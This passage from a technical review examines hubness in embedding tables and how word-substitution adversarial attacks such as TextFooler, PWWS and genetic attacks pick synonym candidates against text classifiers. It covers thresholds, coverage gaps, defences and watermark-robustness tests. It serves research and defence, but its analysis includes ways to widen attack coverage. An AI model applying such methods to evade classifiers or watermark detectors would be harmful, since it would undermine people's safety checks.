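The comparison is more direct for language models, because Nielsen and colleagues compared the vectors in each model's vocabulary with one another. The table covers all five models. A hub is again a token with an N_10 of at least 100.

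| Model | Hubs, raw vectors | Skewness | Largest N_10 | Hubs, length 1 | Skewness | Largest N_10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 219 | 28.1 | 7,010 | 213 | 15.6 | 480 |
| OLMo | 182 | 48.5 | 16,758 | 2 | 2.9 | 153 |
| OPT | 121 | 133.8 | 49,567 | 131 | 187.7 | 17,868 |
| Mistral | 92 | 55.7 | 15,492 | 42 | 48.5 | 5,908 |
| Llama | 154 | 120.0 | 75,630 | 157 | 51.8 | 9,633 |

With raw vectors and Euclidean distance, one token in OPT appears on almost all of the roughly 50,000 lists. Scaling the vectors to length 1 lowers the largest count in every model, but the hubness that remains varies so much that one can't assume a typical amount for an unmeasured table. OLMo is left with two modest hubs, while Llama still has 157, one of which appears on 9,633 lists.

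Nielsen and colleagues call most of these hubs "junk" tokens. In Pythia they include line breaks followed by long runs of spaces, and in OPT they include a padding marker and control characters. Some are pieces of ordinary words, such as "neighb" and "disappe" in Pythia or "glimp" and "supernat" in OLMo. These tokens have no obvious connection in meaning to the hundreds or thousands of others that have them as neighbours.

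Hu (2026), in *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation*, found a somewhat similar pattern using a different count. Hu treated two tokens as neighbours if their cosine similarity exceeded a limit, which was set for each of six open models slightly below the level at which tokens average one neighbour each. A token with many neighbours by this count lies in a crowded region but is not necessarily a hub. In all six models, at least 99 of the 100 tokens with the most neighbours contained no letter or digit. They were closing brackets, semicolons and quotation marks attached to line breaks.

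This crowding is partly due to duplication. Between 26% and 42% of all links joined tokens that differed only in capitalization or surrounding spaces. A word with several such neighbours has a fairly high threshold count but hardly any real alternatives.

Hu also generated random vectors from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as each model's vectors. The random vectors' threshold counts had a similar heavy tail, so a heavy tail alone is not evidence that training has captured anything about meaning. However, the largest connected group held 2% to 13% of the tokens in the real data, compared with 17% to 55% in the random data. Most of the other linked tokens in the real data were in small separate clusters.

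### Frequent words or rare words?

One experiment shows that the hubs can change within a single model. To predict the next token, a language model turns the text so far into a context vector and compares it with the vector of every token in its vocabulary. Nielsen and colleagues treated the ten most probable tokens as the context's ten nearest neighbours. They counted how often each token appeared among these neighbours across 50,000 snippets from each of three text collections.

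The hubs were now ordinary, frequent tokens. For Pythia on one collection, the top five were the line break, "and", "the", the comma and "in". Across models and collections, the Spearman correlation between a hub's N_10 and its frequency in the same collection was between 0.63 and 0.79. The correlation was much lower when the frequencies came from a different kind of text. For Pythia, it fell from 0.71 to 0.25 when Nielsen and colleagues used frequencies from a collection of books instead.

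These hubs are useful for prediction. Pythia's top prediction was correct 39% of the time when it was a hub and 28% of the time when it was not. A model that often predicts "the" will often be correct, because "the" is a common next word.

When Nielsen and colleagues instead compared the vocabulary vectors with one another, either by Euclidean distance or after scaling them to length 1, the correlations between N_10 and frequency ranged from −0.45 to 0.05. Most were close to zero, and most of Pythia's hubs did not occur in the text. Both experiments used the same vocabulary vectors, but they differed in the measure of closeness and in the set of points whose neighbours the researchers listed. Hubs are frequent words when the lists are of the contexts' neighbours, but not when they are of the tokens' neighbours.

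Attacks that look up a word's neighbours make the second kind of comparison, but usually in a table of whole words, where the evidence on frequency is less direct. Schnabel, Labutov and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluation methods for unsupervised word embeddings*, took the words of a standard similarity test, listed each word's 1,000 nearest neighbours by cosine, and looked up how frequent the neighbours were. They found that words near the top of the lists were more frequent than those further down. They plotted this for only one table, C&W, and fitted a power law with an exponent of 0.17. If the average frequency rank grows at that rate, words in thousandth place are about 3.2 times as far down the frequency ranking as words in first place.

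This result may not show that frequent words become hubs, because the test contains many everyday words, such as "money" and "stock", whose neighbours may be frequent only because the words themselves are. Rare words could have quite different neighbours.

Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2016), in *Problems With Evaluation of Word Embeddings Using Word Similarity Tasks*, describe the same power law as a relation between a word's frequency and that of its neighbours. The plot doesn't show that, since one of its axes is the neighbour's position on the list. However, *Why Do Embedding Spaces Look as They Do?*, an anonymous paper submitted to a 2022 conference, gives separate support for the idea. It examined eight English tables made with three common programs, word2vec, GloVe and fastText. In all eight, frequent words tended to have more frequent neighbours than rare words did. The tendency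 was strongest in the three GloVe tables and weakest in the word2vec table.

That pattern limits how high a frequent word's N_k can be. Most words in a vocabulary are rare, so most neighbour lists belong to rare words. If those lists mainly contain other rare words, a frequent word can appear in most other frequent words' lists and still have a lower N_k than an obscure string in the middle of a large cluster of rare ones.

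Researchers disagree about why frequency matters. The anonymous paper treats the pattern as a property of language because it appears with different programs and texts. Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022) tested this more directly in *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*. They trained word2vec, GloVe and fastText on the English Wikipedia, sorted the words into frequency bands, and computed the average cosine of 500 random pairs for each combination of bands. With all three programs, the average was highest between frequent words. GloVe also gave fairly high values to pairs of words with similar frequency and low values to pairs of one very frequent and one rare word.

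They then shuffled all the words of Wikipedia into random order and trained the programs again. Every word kept its frequency, but the words around it were no longer related to its meaning. Frequent words were still the most similar to one another, whereas all frequency bands should have had the same average cosine if the vectors reflected only meaning. The dependence on frequency persisted in all 78 combinations of program and training settings that Valentini and colleagues tried.

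The shuffling experiment is stronger evidence than agreement between programs, since different programs may share a flaw. Schnabel and colleagues had trained GloVe and word2vec on the same text and found that their vectors, all of length 1, held very different amounts of information about word frequency, which is another reason to doubt that language alone is responsible. In GloVe, a simple classifier could tell frequent words from rare ones almost perfectly at some cut-offs. Still, Valentini and colleagues measured the average similarity of random pairs, not nearest neighbours, so some of the pattern in the neighbour lists may reflect meaning.

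None of these studies of whole-word tables reports N_k by word frequency. Their results make it plausible that GloVe has separate hubs for frequent and rare words, because the two groups are far apart. Word2vec could have frequent hubs under cosine similarity and rare hubs under raw distance, since the average cosines point to frequent words, while the raw distances of Trost and Klakow point to the entries near the origin, which are mostly rare.

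### The same word in another training run

Retraining on the same text also changes neighbour lists, because each run starts from different random vectors. Wendlandt, Kummerfeld and Mihalcea (2018), in *Factors Influencing the Surprising Instability of Word Embeddings*, measured how many of a word's ten nearest neighbours by cosine stay the same between runs. In three word2vec runs on arts articles from the New York Times, two lists for "international" shared four words on average. Only "metropolitan" and "national" were on all three lists, while "Philadelphia", "chicago" and "jazz" were each on only one.

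An attack using these tables would have had mostly different candidates for "international" each time, even with the same text and program.

In ten runs of word2vec on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, rare words were the least stable, as might be expected since the program has seen the fewest examples of them. Stability varied widely among words of medium frequency, and even words with 100 to 200 occurrences were often unstable. With GloVe, stability was about the same at all frequencies.

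Wendlandt and colleagues then tried to predict stability from many properties at once, across several text collections and training programs. Their model explained about 30% of the variation whether or not it included frequency, and they concluded that frequency is not a major factor. Part of speech mattered more. On average, numerals kept 47% of their neighbours, nouns 30% and punctuation marks 22%. But this analysis covered only the 2,521 words that occur in all seven text collections, so it left out the rarest words. Rare words therefore have the least stable lists in word2vec, but this is not a general rule.

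A hub could drop off some lists and join others without any change in its N_k, so unstable lists don't necessarily mean unstable hubs. Wendlandt and colleagues did not count k-occurrences, but Nielsen and colleagues did, at several points during the training of Pythia. With vectors of length 1, no token had an N_10 of 100 or more after 512, 4,000 or 16,000 training steps. There were 8 such hubs after 64,000 steps and 213 at the end of training, after 143,000 steps. The skewness rose from 0.4 to 15.6.

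The absence of hubs early in training fits the simulations of normal data under cosine similarity. Pythia's vocabulary and number of dimensions stayed the same throughout, so neither can explain why hubs appeared late. Training must have moved the vectors into an arrangement where some tokens are near neighbours of unusually many others.

The number of hubs changed differently during training when measured by raw Euclidean distance. By that measure, Pythia had 849 hubs after 512 steps, 126 after 4,000 and 219 at the end. A token could be a hub early in training but not later, or by one measure but not the other, so hub status depends on the vectors and the measure used to compare them. Counter-fitting moves word vectors after training, so finding the hubs for an attack that uses counter-fitted vectors requires counting neighbours in those vectors.

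## How do attacks choose substitutes, and which words have none?

Many attacks look up substitutes in a table of counter-fitted vectors, because ordinary vectors can place opposites close together. Counter-fitting brings some words close to their synonyms but has little effect on the rest, so it strongly affects which words an attack can replace.

### What counter-fitting moves

*Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues, 2016) starts with a finished table of word vectors and two lists, one of synonym pairs and one of antonym pairs. Its method adjusts the vectors in small steps to reduce a total penalty. If a and b are two words' original vectors and a′ and b′ are the adjusted ones, each pair adds the following to the total, apart from constant weights.

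| Pair of words | Penalty | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Listed antonyms | max(0, cos(a′, b′)) | Pushes them apart until they are at right angles |
| Listed synonyms | 1 − cos(a′, b′) | Pulls them together until they point the same way |
| Close neighbours in the original table | max(0, cos(a, b) − cos(a′, b′)) | Stops them from drifting apart |

Close neighbours are words whose original vectors have a cosine of at least 0.8, which corresponds to a radius of 0.2 when distance is 1 minus the cosine. Mrkšić and colleagues found little difference in quality for radii between 0.2 and 0.4. The whole procedure takes less than two minutes on a laptop.

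If a word is on neither list and had no close neighbours in the original table, none of the penalties involves its vector, so the vector doesn't move. If it did have a close neighbour, and that neighbour moves towards a synonym of its own, the unlisted word follows. *Semantic Specialisation of Distributional Word Vector Spaces using Monolingual and Cross-Lingual Constraints* (2017) describes counter-fitting as designed to pull a word's neighbourhood along with it. But the penalty drops to zero once the two words are as close as they were before, so they don't end up any closer. In either case, the unlisted word gains a neighbour only if some other word happens to land next to it.

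Listed synonyms can gain much more similarity, because their penalty reaches zero only when the two vectors point the same way. Words with several listed synonyms should therefore form tight groups, while much of the remaining vocabulary stays as sparse as before.

The penalty for separating original neighbours also keeps those on neither list close together, even if they are not synonyms. Roth and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they describe it as a table in which only synonyms are close to each other.

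### The rules for picking candidates

*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) describes one of the earliest attacks to use these vectors, a genetic algorithm that keeps a population of altered texts, makes random substitutions in them and combines the most promising ones. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), a software library that reimplements many published attacks, gives its full settings. The program fetches each word's eight nearest neighbours and discards any beyond a distance of 0.5. A language model then keeps at most four candidates for each position. The attack never replaces stop words (very common words such as "the" and "of"), and it changes at most 20% of the words in a text.

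According to *Don't Search for a Search Method* (Berger, Riezler and colleagues, 2021), TextFooler takes a word's 50 nearest neighbours and keeps those that have a cosine of at least 0.7 with the word and pass its checks on part of speech and sentence similarity. *SemRoDe* (Formento, Feng and colleagues, 2024), a study of how to defend classifiers, sets the limit for sentence similarity at an angle of 0.5 radians, or about 29 degrees, between the vectors of the two sentences.

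Other attacks keep only one half of the rule, either the distance limit or the fixed number of neighbours. *Adversarial Training with Fast Gradient Projection Method* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) accepts every word within a distance of 0.5. *HQA-VLAttack* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which attacks models that match pictures with captions, accepts every word with a cosine similarity above 0.4. *TextHacker* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) and *PivotAttack* take a fixed number of nearest neighbours and state no distance limit. *S-GBT* still uses both halves, taking the eight nearest neighbours within a distance of 0.5.

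| Rule | Most neighbours | Limit as stated | Cosine limit for vectors of length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzantot's attack in *TextAttack* | 8 | "mse" distance 0.5 | 0.75, if this is the squared distance |
| TextFooler | 50 | cosine 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Wang and colleagues | none | Euclidean distance 0.5 | 0.875 |
| Yu and colleagues | m | none | none |
| *PivotAttack* | M | none | none |
| *HQA-VLAttack* | none | cosine 0.4 | 0.4 |
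| *S-GBT* | 8 | Euclidean distance 0.5 | 0.875 |

Three of these rules use the number 0.5, but not always for the same quantity. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance is 2 − 2 cos(a, b). A distance of 0.5 is a squared distance of 0.25, which corresponds to a cosine of 0.875 or an angle of 29 degrees. A squared distance of 0.5 corresponds to a cosine of 0.75 or an angle of 41 degrees, so it allows more distant words.

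Wang and colleagues limit the Euclidean distance to 0.5, which corresponds to a cosine of 0.875 if their vectors have length 1. The setting in *TextAttack* is called "max_mse_dist", and MSE normally stands for mean squared error, the average of the squared differences over all the numbers in a vector. With 300 numbers, a limit of 0.5 on that average would allow a squared distance of up to 150. Two vectors of length 1 can never have a squared distance above 4, so the limit would exclude nothing. It makes sense only if the program adds up the squared differences without averaging them, which gives a cosine of 0.75. Anyone who copies "δ = 0.5" from one paper into another program may therefore change the rule without noticing.

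The table's figure of 0.875 for *S-GBT* is also uncertain, because it applies only if the vectors were scaled to length 1. *S-GBT* applies its limit to distances between GloVe vectors and doesn't mention scaling them. If two vectors each had a length of 5, a distance of 0.5 would require a cosine of 0.995, and hardly any words would have a neighbour.

### How many words have a candidate?

Berger and colleagues counted neighbours in the table of 65,713 counter-fitted word vectors that comes with the *TextAttack* library. They describe the vectors as counter-fitted GloVe, but the library's label, "paragramcf", suggests that they were built from Paragram, a set of vectors already adjusted to bring related words together. At a minimum cosine similarity of 0.9, which the library's developers had used to compare attacks, a word has 0.72 neighbours on average. Among words with at least one neighbour,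 the average is 2.63.

These two averages are enough to work out how many words have none. If p is the share of words with at least one neighbour, then

0.72 = p × 2.63, so p = 0.27

About 18,000 words have a candidate at this limit, and about 47,700 (73% of the vocabulary) have none. Because the published averages are rounded, the exact share of words with a candidate could be anywhere from 27.1% to 27.6%.

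An average below one guarantees that some words have no neighbour, but more words have none than chance would produce. If the same number of neighbours were scattered over the vocabulary at random, the counts would follow a Poisson distribution with mean 0.72, so about 49% of words would have no neighbour and the rest would have 1.4 each on average. In the real table, the neighbours are concentrated in a smaller group of words, as we would expect if counter-fitting moves listed synonyms closer together and leaves many other words where they were.

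Berger and colleagues also plotted histograms of how many neighbours each word has, using two definitions of a neighbourhood. They drew each histogram on linear and logarithmic scales so that outliers would be visible. The averages therefore don't show that a few words have unusually many neighbours.

If one word is within the threshold of another, each is a neighbour of the other, so the 47,700 words without a neighbour are not neighbours of any other word. An attack using this rule can neither replace these words nor use them as substitutes, so it makes all its substitutions within the other 27% of the vocabulary.

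The share that an attack can use is even smaller. In their experiments, Berger and colleagues also required a substitute to have the same part of speech as the original word, and the whole sentence to score at least 0.9 on BERTScore, which compares two sentences using vectors from a language model. Either filter can remove a word's only neighbour.

Lowering the cosine limit can only add candidates, because every neighbour at 0.9 is also a neighbour at a lower limit. At least 27% of this vocabulary would therefore have candidates at the limits of 0.875, 0.75, 0.7 and 0.4 in the table of rules. The published averages don't show how much larger the share would be, so the figure of 73% without candidates should not be applied to TextFooler, whose limit is 0.7.

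### Coverage of a vocabulary and coverage of a text

The 27% is a type coverage, meaning that it counts each word in the vocabulary once. Token coverage counts the words of a running text, including repetitions. The following invented review shows the difference:

"The film is dull and the acting in the film is awful, but Streep is superb."

The text has 16 words, 11 of them different. Suppose an attack has candidates for "film", "dull", "awful" and "superb". It skips the stop words, and "acting" and "Streep" have no neighbour within its threshold.

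| | Words | With a candidate | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types (different words) | 11 | 4 | 36% |
| Tokens (all words) | 16 | 5 | 31% |

Token coverage is lower than type coverage because the uncovered words "the" and "is" each occur three times, while "film" is the only covered word that repeats. If the attack had a candidate for "is", type coverage would rise to 5 out of 11 (45%), but token coverage would overtake it, rising to 8 out of 16 (50%).

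The same thing happens on a larger scale in real text, where a few hundred common words account for much of what people write. The rare words that fill most of a vocabulary lower its type coverage but hardly affect token coverage, because they seldom occur. Stop words mainly lower token coverage, since they are a tiny part of the vocabulary but a large part of any text. The 27% therefore can't be used to estimate how much of a text an attack can change.

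Berger and colleagues don't report token coverage, but the number of queries made by one of their simplest attacks allows a rough estimate. The attack visits the words of a text in random order. For each word with any permitted candidates, it picks one at random and submits the altered text to the victim model, stopping if the label changes. With the strict limits, it made an average of 5.4 queries per film review. If one of those queries was for the unaltered text, the attack found candidates for between four and five words per review on average. The reviews average about 20 words, so token coverage after all the filters was probably between a fifth and just over a quarter. Coverage may be slightly higher, because the attack sometimes succeeded before visiting every word.

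Neither kind of coverage takes into account how much each word matters to the classifier. In the invented review, all three words that express an opinion have candidates, so an attack could be effective even though token coverage is only 31%. If the classifier relied mainly on the name "Streep", which has none, an attack with the same coverage would have little effect.

### Which words lack candidates?

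Some words, such as stop words, have no candidates because the attack excludes them. *SEP-Attack* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) goes further and replaces only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, so pronouns, prepositions and conjunctions have no candidates regardless of their vectors.

Words outside the table's vocabulary are the best documented of the other cases. They have no vector, so they have no neighbours at any threshold. Formento and colleagues compared the 65,713 counter-fitted words with a GloVe table of 400,000 entries and found 62,951 in both. The other GloVe entries, about 337,000 or 84%, have no counter-fitted vector. Models such as BERT can still process these words as sequences of fragments, so a classifier may rely on a word that the attack cannot look up.

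The evidence on technical terms is indirect. The larger table probably contains many specialist terms that the smaller one lacks, because these terms are rare and smaller vocabularies usually keep the more common words. But Formento and colleagues don't categorize the missing entries. Even a technical term with a vector may have no candidates if it is on neither of the lists that guide counter-fitting.

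The claim about names is also an inference. A thesaurus has no synonyms for most surnames, so counter-fitting has few words to move closer to them. This fits an example in *SemRoDe*, where TextFooler changed five words in a short news item about the golfer Tiger Woods, including "top" and "majors", but left "Tiger", "Woods" and the company name "NEC" unchanged. The example is weak evidence, because TextFooler stops as soon as the label changes and may not have reached the names.

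Whether a number has substitutes depends on the embedding table and the attack's filters. Synonym lists are unlikely to offer any, and the part-of-speech rule in *SEP-Attack* would exclude numbers if its tagger treats numerals as a separate class. But numbers can be close together even without counter-fitting, because they occur in similar contexts. When Wendlandt and colleagues retrained embeddings, numerals kept more of their nearest neighbours than nouns did. A table that includes years may well place "1997" next to "1998", and an attack without a suitable filter could then swap them.

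### Other sources of substitutes

Two of the attacks that *S-GBT* uses as tests take their substitutes from reference works compiled by people rather than from an embedding table. PWWS uses WordNet, a database that groups English words into sets of synonyms. PSO replaces a word with one that has matching sememes, the basic units that HowNet uses to describe word meanings.

These sources also have gaps. WordNet has 147,306 entries, more than twice as many as the counter-fitted table, but Formento and colleagues found only 31,233 words in both, or 47.5% of the counter-fitted words. The true gap is probably smaller, since WordNet lists "film" but not "films", and programs that search it usually remove such endings first. But a word with an entry may still have no synonym, because some of WordNet's synonym sets contain only one word.

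Some attacks instead hide a word and have a masked language model predict what could fill the gap from the surrounding words. The model can rank its whole vocabulary for any gap, so every word has candidates, even a surname or a word the model has never seen. Roth and colleagues add that the candidates suit the context and are seldom rare words, which readers might find suspicious. Embedding tables and synonym lists, by contrast, often supply a substitute for the wrong sense of a word. But a masked model is slower and needs more memory, and an attack can't store the candidates for reuse because they change with each text.

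The other weakness is that a word can fit the gap without having the right meaning. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a model may fill the gap between "I" and "you" with "love" or "hate". A masked model thus solves the problem of missing candidates but brings back the antonyms that counter-fitting was meant to remove.

Formento and colleagues measured how much the candidates from four sources overlap. For each word that two sources share, they divided the number of candidates found in both by the number found in either. The table gives the average over words, with the highest value for any word in brackets.

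| | WordNet | Masked model | GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-fitted vectors | 1.6% (23.4%) | 3.6% (38%) | 10.4% (73%) |
| WordNet | – | 2.0% (11.3%) | 2.4% (22%) |
| Masked model | – | – | 9.0% (81.8%) |

If two sources each offered 50 candidates for a word, an overlap of 3.6% would mean sharing between three and four candidates, and 10.4% would mean sharing about nine. Almost 96% of the counter-fitted words are also in the GloVe table, so the low overlap between those two comes almost entirely from different neighbours rather than different vocabularies.

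The overlap figures for WordNet understate its agreement with the counter-fitted neighbours because WordNet's lists are short. If WordNet offered five synonyms and all five were among 50 counter-fitted neighbours, the overlap would be only 10%. With lists of those sizes, the average of 1.6% would mean a little less than one shared word, which is still poor agreement between two sources that are both supposed to supply synonyms.

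The overlaps show that a word's candidates depend largely on which source the attack uses. A word that is isolated in a counter-fitted table may have several synonyms in WordNet, and an attack that drew on both could replace it. The overlaps don't show how many words lack candidates in every source.

*HQA-VLAttack* draws candidates from two sources. If a word has a counter-fitted vector, the attack takes all the words whose cosine with it is above 0.4. If the word has no such vector, a masked model supplies ten candidates. Because the attack uses the masked model only when the vector is missing, an isolated word, which has a vector but no neighbour above 0.4, gets no candidates. There may be few such words at a limit as low as 0.4, but a limit of 0.9 would leave 73% of the words in the vector table without candidates.

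A simple change could close this gap. The attack would consult the masked model whenever the candidate set is empty for any reason. It would then cover almost every word, but the candidates would vary in quality. Words with close neighbours would get substitutes from a table designed to exclude antonyms, while isolated words would get whatever fits the sentence.

*Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) describes another attack, GAversary, which hides a word and uses up to four words on either side to estimate a vector for the gap. Its candidates are the words in the counter-fitted table nearest to that vector by Euclidean distance. A word's isolation in the table no longer prevents the attack from replacing it, because the search starts from the estimated vector, which belongs to no word. In the translation experiments of Dinu and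 colleagues, searches from such points produced larger hubs than searches from words' own vectors. This may also happen with GAversary and is worth checking.

An attacker could also ask a large language model for synonyms that suit a particular sentence. Before filtering, the model would probably suggest something for almost any word, including technical terms and names. The drawbacks would be similar to those of masked models, because each request takes time and the answers depend on the sentence. The candidates would also vary with the wording of the request, so two researchers using the same model might test a classifier with different substitutes. These expectations are based on how language models work. To measure how much they improve coverage, researchers would need to count the candidates they return for a fixed list of words.

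### When 30% is less than 30%

Missing synonyms also affect tests that replace words at random, without trying to fool a classifier, such as some tests of watermarks. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that a language model leaves in its text so that a detector can recognise the text as machine-made. In *SLAM*, Harel-Canada and Sahai (2026) replaced words in watermarked texts and ran the detector again to see whether their watermark survived editing.

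In one test, each word had a 30% chance of being replaced by a random synonym from WordNet. If a word had no synonym, the program kept it. Harel-Canada and Sahai point out that the effective rate was therefore "materially lower than 30%", though they don't give the actual figure. If every word has the same chance of selection, then

real substitution rate = nominal rate × token coverage

At a token coverage of 50%, a nominal 30% becomes 15%. At the invented film review's coverage of 31%, it becomes about 9%, or between one and two words out of 16.

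A second test used BERT as a masked language model. It masked 30% of the words with at least four letters, one at a time, and replaced each with BERT's top prediction other than the original word. Because BERT always produces a prediction, this test replaced the full 30%. Harel-Canada and Sahai call it strictly more aggressive than the WordNet test.

The BERT test is more aggressive towards the words that carry most of the meaning, but it doesn't necessarily change more of the text than the WordNet test. Its 30% is a share of only the longer words, those with at least four letters. The film review has seven such words out of 16, so the BERT test changes about two words, or 13% of the whole text. The WordNet test would change more than that if WordNet had synonyms for more than seven of the 16 words.

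In a third test, the program aimed to replace 15% of the words with unrelated words of similar length from the other texts in the test. It again kept a word when it found no match, but matches were easy to find, and the real rate was only slightly below 15%. The gap between nominal and real rates thus depends on how strict the rule for substitutes is. Two tests described as "30% substitution" may have changed quite different amounts of text, and the simplest safeguard is to report the share of words that actually changed.

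## Do the same few words keep turning up as substitutes?

If an attack takes its candidates straight from k-nearest-neighbour lists, a hub with an N_50 of 3,000 is a candidate for 3,000 words, while an antihub is a candidate for hardly any. Most of those 3,000 words probably have little to do with one another. We would then expect a few hubs to turn up repeatedly in attacked texts, often where they make no sense.

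### What a threshold does to the prediction

A similarity threshold shortens a hub's reach. Before any further filters, the number of words that w can replace is

R(w) = number of words v such that w is among the k nearest neighbours of v and cos(v, w) ≥ t

The number of words that w can replace can't exceed N_k(w) or w's threshold count. Suppose 3,000 words list a hub among their nearest neighbours, and 600 of them have a cosine of at least 0.5 with it, 40 at least 0.7, and two at least 0.9. The hub can replace all 3,000 words if the attack sets no threshold, but only 600, 40 or two at those thresholds.

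Hubness hardly matters when the similarity threshold is strict. In the counter-fitted table that many attacks use, words have an average of 0.72 neighbours at a cosine threshold of 0.9, so at most 1.4% of them can have 50 or more. For the rest, a maximum of 50 neighbours excludes nothing, and the threshold alone determines the candidates. Because cosine similarity is symmetric, a word can then replace about as many words as can replace it.

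A loose distance limit brings the hubs back, because it lets through more of the distant, central words that fill the neighbour lists of words in sparse regions.

How often a hub turns up also depends on which words it can replace. A hub that is among the 50 nearest neighbours of 3,000 obscure chemical names will hardly ever be substituted into a film review, while a word with an N_50 of 60 may appear often if "good" and "film" are among those 60 words. A fair prediction would therefore weight each word that a substitute can replace by how often that word occurs in the texts under attack.

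No study appears to have measured N_k for the substitutes that word-substitution attacks actually choose, so the evidence that follows is indirect. Most research connecting hubs with attacks concerns search systems. *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* (2024) shows that an attacker can craft an image or sound whose vector is close to those of very many unrelated queries, and *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (2026) looks for such planted items. These attacks create a new hub, whereas a word-substitution attack can only use the hubs already in the table, which is fixed.

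### Substitutes are usually rare words

The best-documented pattern is that attacks replace common words with rarer ones. *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* (Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues, 2020) compared four attacks on film-review classifiers. RANDOM picks words at random and replaces each with a random WordNet synonym. PRIORITIZED also picks words at random, but chooses the synonym that changes the classifier's confidence most. PWWS chooses both the words and their WordNet synonyms by their effect on the classifier. GENETIC is the genetic algorithm that uses counter-fitted neighbours.

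The table shows typical numbers of occurrences in the training data, converted from their average log frequencies on the IMDb reviews. RoBERTa is a variant of BERT, and the LSTM is an older, weaker kind of network.

| Attack | Replaced word, RoBERTa | Substitute, RoBERTa | Replaced word, LSTM | Substitute, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RANDOM | 2,000 | 30 | 2,000 | 33 |
| PRIORITIZED | 2,000 | 37 | 2,000 | 16 |
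| GENETIC | 670 | 40 | 490 | 22 |
| PWWS | 990 | 81 | 600 | 33 |

The gap is very large, but the first row shows that it can arise without hubs or a sophisticated attack. RANDOM uses no word vectors and picks synonyms without using the classifier, yet its gap is the widest of the four against RoBERTa. Running text consists mostly of common words, and most synonyms of a common word are rarer than the word itself, so any attack that swaps words for synonyms will tend to replace them with rarer ones.

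The gap is useful for defence whatever its cause. Mozes and colleagues built a detector that takes each word below a certain frequency and looks up its nearest neighbours in a GloVe table and its synonyms in WordNet. If the most frequent of these is more common than the word itself, the detector swaps it in. It then runs the classifier on both versions. If X is the text as received, X′ the version with commoner words, and y the label that the classifier gave to X, the detector flags the text when

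f(X)_y − f(X′)_y > γ

where f(X)_y is the classifier's confidence in y. The researchers set γ so that the detector flagged no more than 10% of unaltered validation texts.

In one of their examples, PWWS changed "smart" to "impertinent" and "sweet" to "odoriferous" in a line praising a romantic comedy, which flipped RoBERTa's label to negative. The detector restored both words, and RoBERTa was again 99.9% confident that the line was positive. On IMDb, the detector caught 81.5% of GENETIC's successful examples against RoBERTa and 76.4% of PWWS's, while wrongly flagging 9.3% of unaltered reviews. On SST-2, where the texts are much shorter, it caught only 57.0% of GENETIC's and 65.6% of PWWS's.

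Hubness could also affect the detector, because it too relies on neighbour lists. If a frequent word appears on the lists of many rare words, the detector would repeatedly select it as the substitute, whether or not its meaning fits.

Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, found a similar gap using different attacks. They attacked BERT on 1,000 news items and 1,000 Yelp reviews and looked up how often each word occurred in the training data.

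| Attack | Source of substitutes | Original word, news (median) | Substitute, news | Original word, Yelp | Substitute, Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Counter-fitted vectors | 736 | 18 | 4,240 | 19 |
| PWWS | WordNet | 889 | 24 | 5,715 | 13 |
| BERT-Attack | Masked model | 585 | 344 | 4,521 | 3,398 |
| BAE | Masked model | 617 | 4 | 4,601 | 44 |

Of the four attacks, only TextFooler takes its candidates from neighbour lists in an embedding table. Its substitutes are about as rare as those of PWWS, and BAE's are even rarer on the news items, so rare substitutes are not a sign of hubs. They would be weak evidence even if only TextFooler used them, because it is still unclear whether the hubs in whole-word embedding tables are frequent or rare words.

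An attack can also do well with common words. BERT-Attack uses them, and it fooled BERT on 79% of the news items and 93% of the reviews. Hauser and colleagues suggest that its loose similarity limits let it find more effective words, whereas the other attacks have to choose among similar words and rely on those unfamiliar to the model.

They also found that all four attacks tend to favour substitutes with a low cosine similarity to the original word. This matters for hubs because these are the candidates that a loose threshold adds. But there are usually more candidates at low similarities, so the finding doesn't show that the attacks were choosing hubs.

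### Unrelated substitutes

Hubs should also produce substitutes with little connection to the words they replace, and attacks produce many of these. Hauser and colleagues asked crowdworkers to rate, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), whether replacing one word with another preserves the meaning. They tested 100 word pairs per attack without context and another 100 with the surrounding words.

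TextFooler's substitutions averaged 3.88 without context and 3.47 with it, and 24% of those rated in context scored above 5 ("somewhat agree"). When an attack changes several words, every substitution has to be acceptable. If each has a 24% chance, the chance that all are acceptable is about 6% for two words and about 1% for three. Hauser and colleagues accounted for the number of words each attack changes and estimated that about 4% of TextFooler's successful attacks and about 1% of BAE's preserve the meaning. The calculation assumes that the substitutions in a text are independent, which they are not.

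PWWS takes its substitutes from a thesaurus, yet it scored 3.83 without context, almost the same as TextFooler. Poor substitutes, like rare ones, are therefore not specific to neighbour lists.

In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2022) took the words that TextFooler had replaced in news items and found each word's 30 nearest neighbours in a counter-fitted embedding table. On average, the 30 neighbours included 0.22 synonyms in the right sense, 1.01 synonyms in another sense, 1.55 other forms of the same word and no antonyms. The remaining 27.22, or 91% of the neighbours, were none of these.

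That figure overstates the problem somewhat, because only words listed as synonyms in WordNet were counted as synonyms, and no human rated the others. Still, the example substitutes look poor. The list for "team" includes "appliance", "accoutrements" and "chore", and the list for "on" includes "pour", "sur" and "sobre", which look like French and Spanish prepositions.

These neighbours look like hubs, but a hub has to recur across lists. No word appears twice in the lists that Chiang and Lee print for "on", "private" and "team". Three lists are far too few to rule hubs out, since even a very large hub that was on 5% of all lists would be missing from all three 86% of the time.

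Their results for PWWS are another reason to be cautious about attributing the pattern to embedding geometry. PWWS replaced 26,600 words, but only about 20% received a synonym in the right sense, while 75% received a synonym for a different sense. For example, it changed "around the world" to "around the cosmos".

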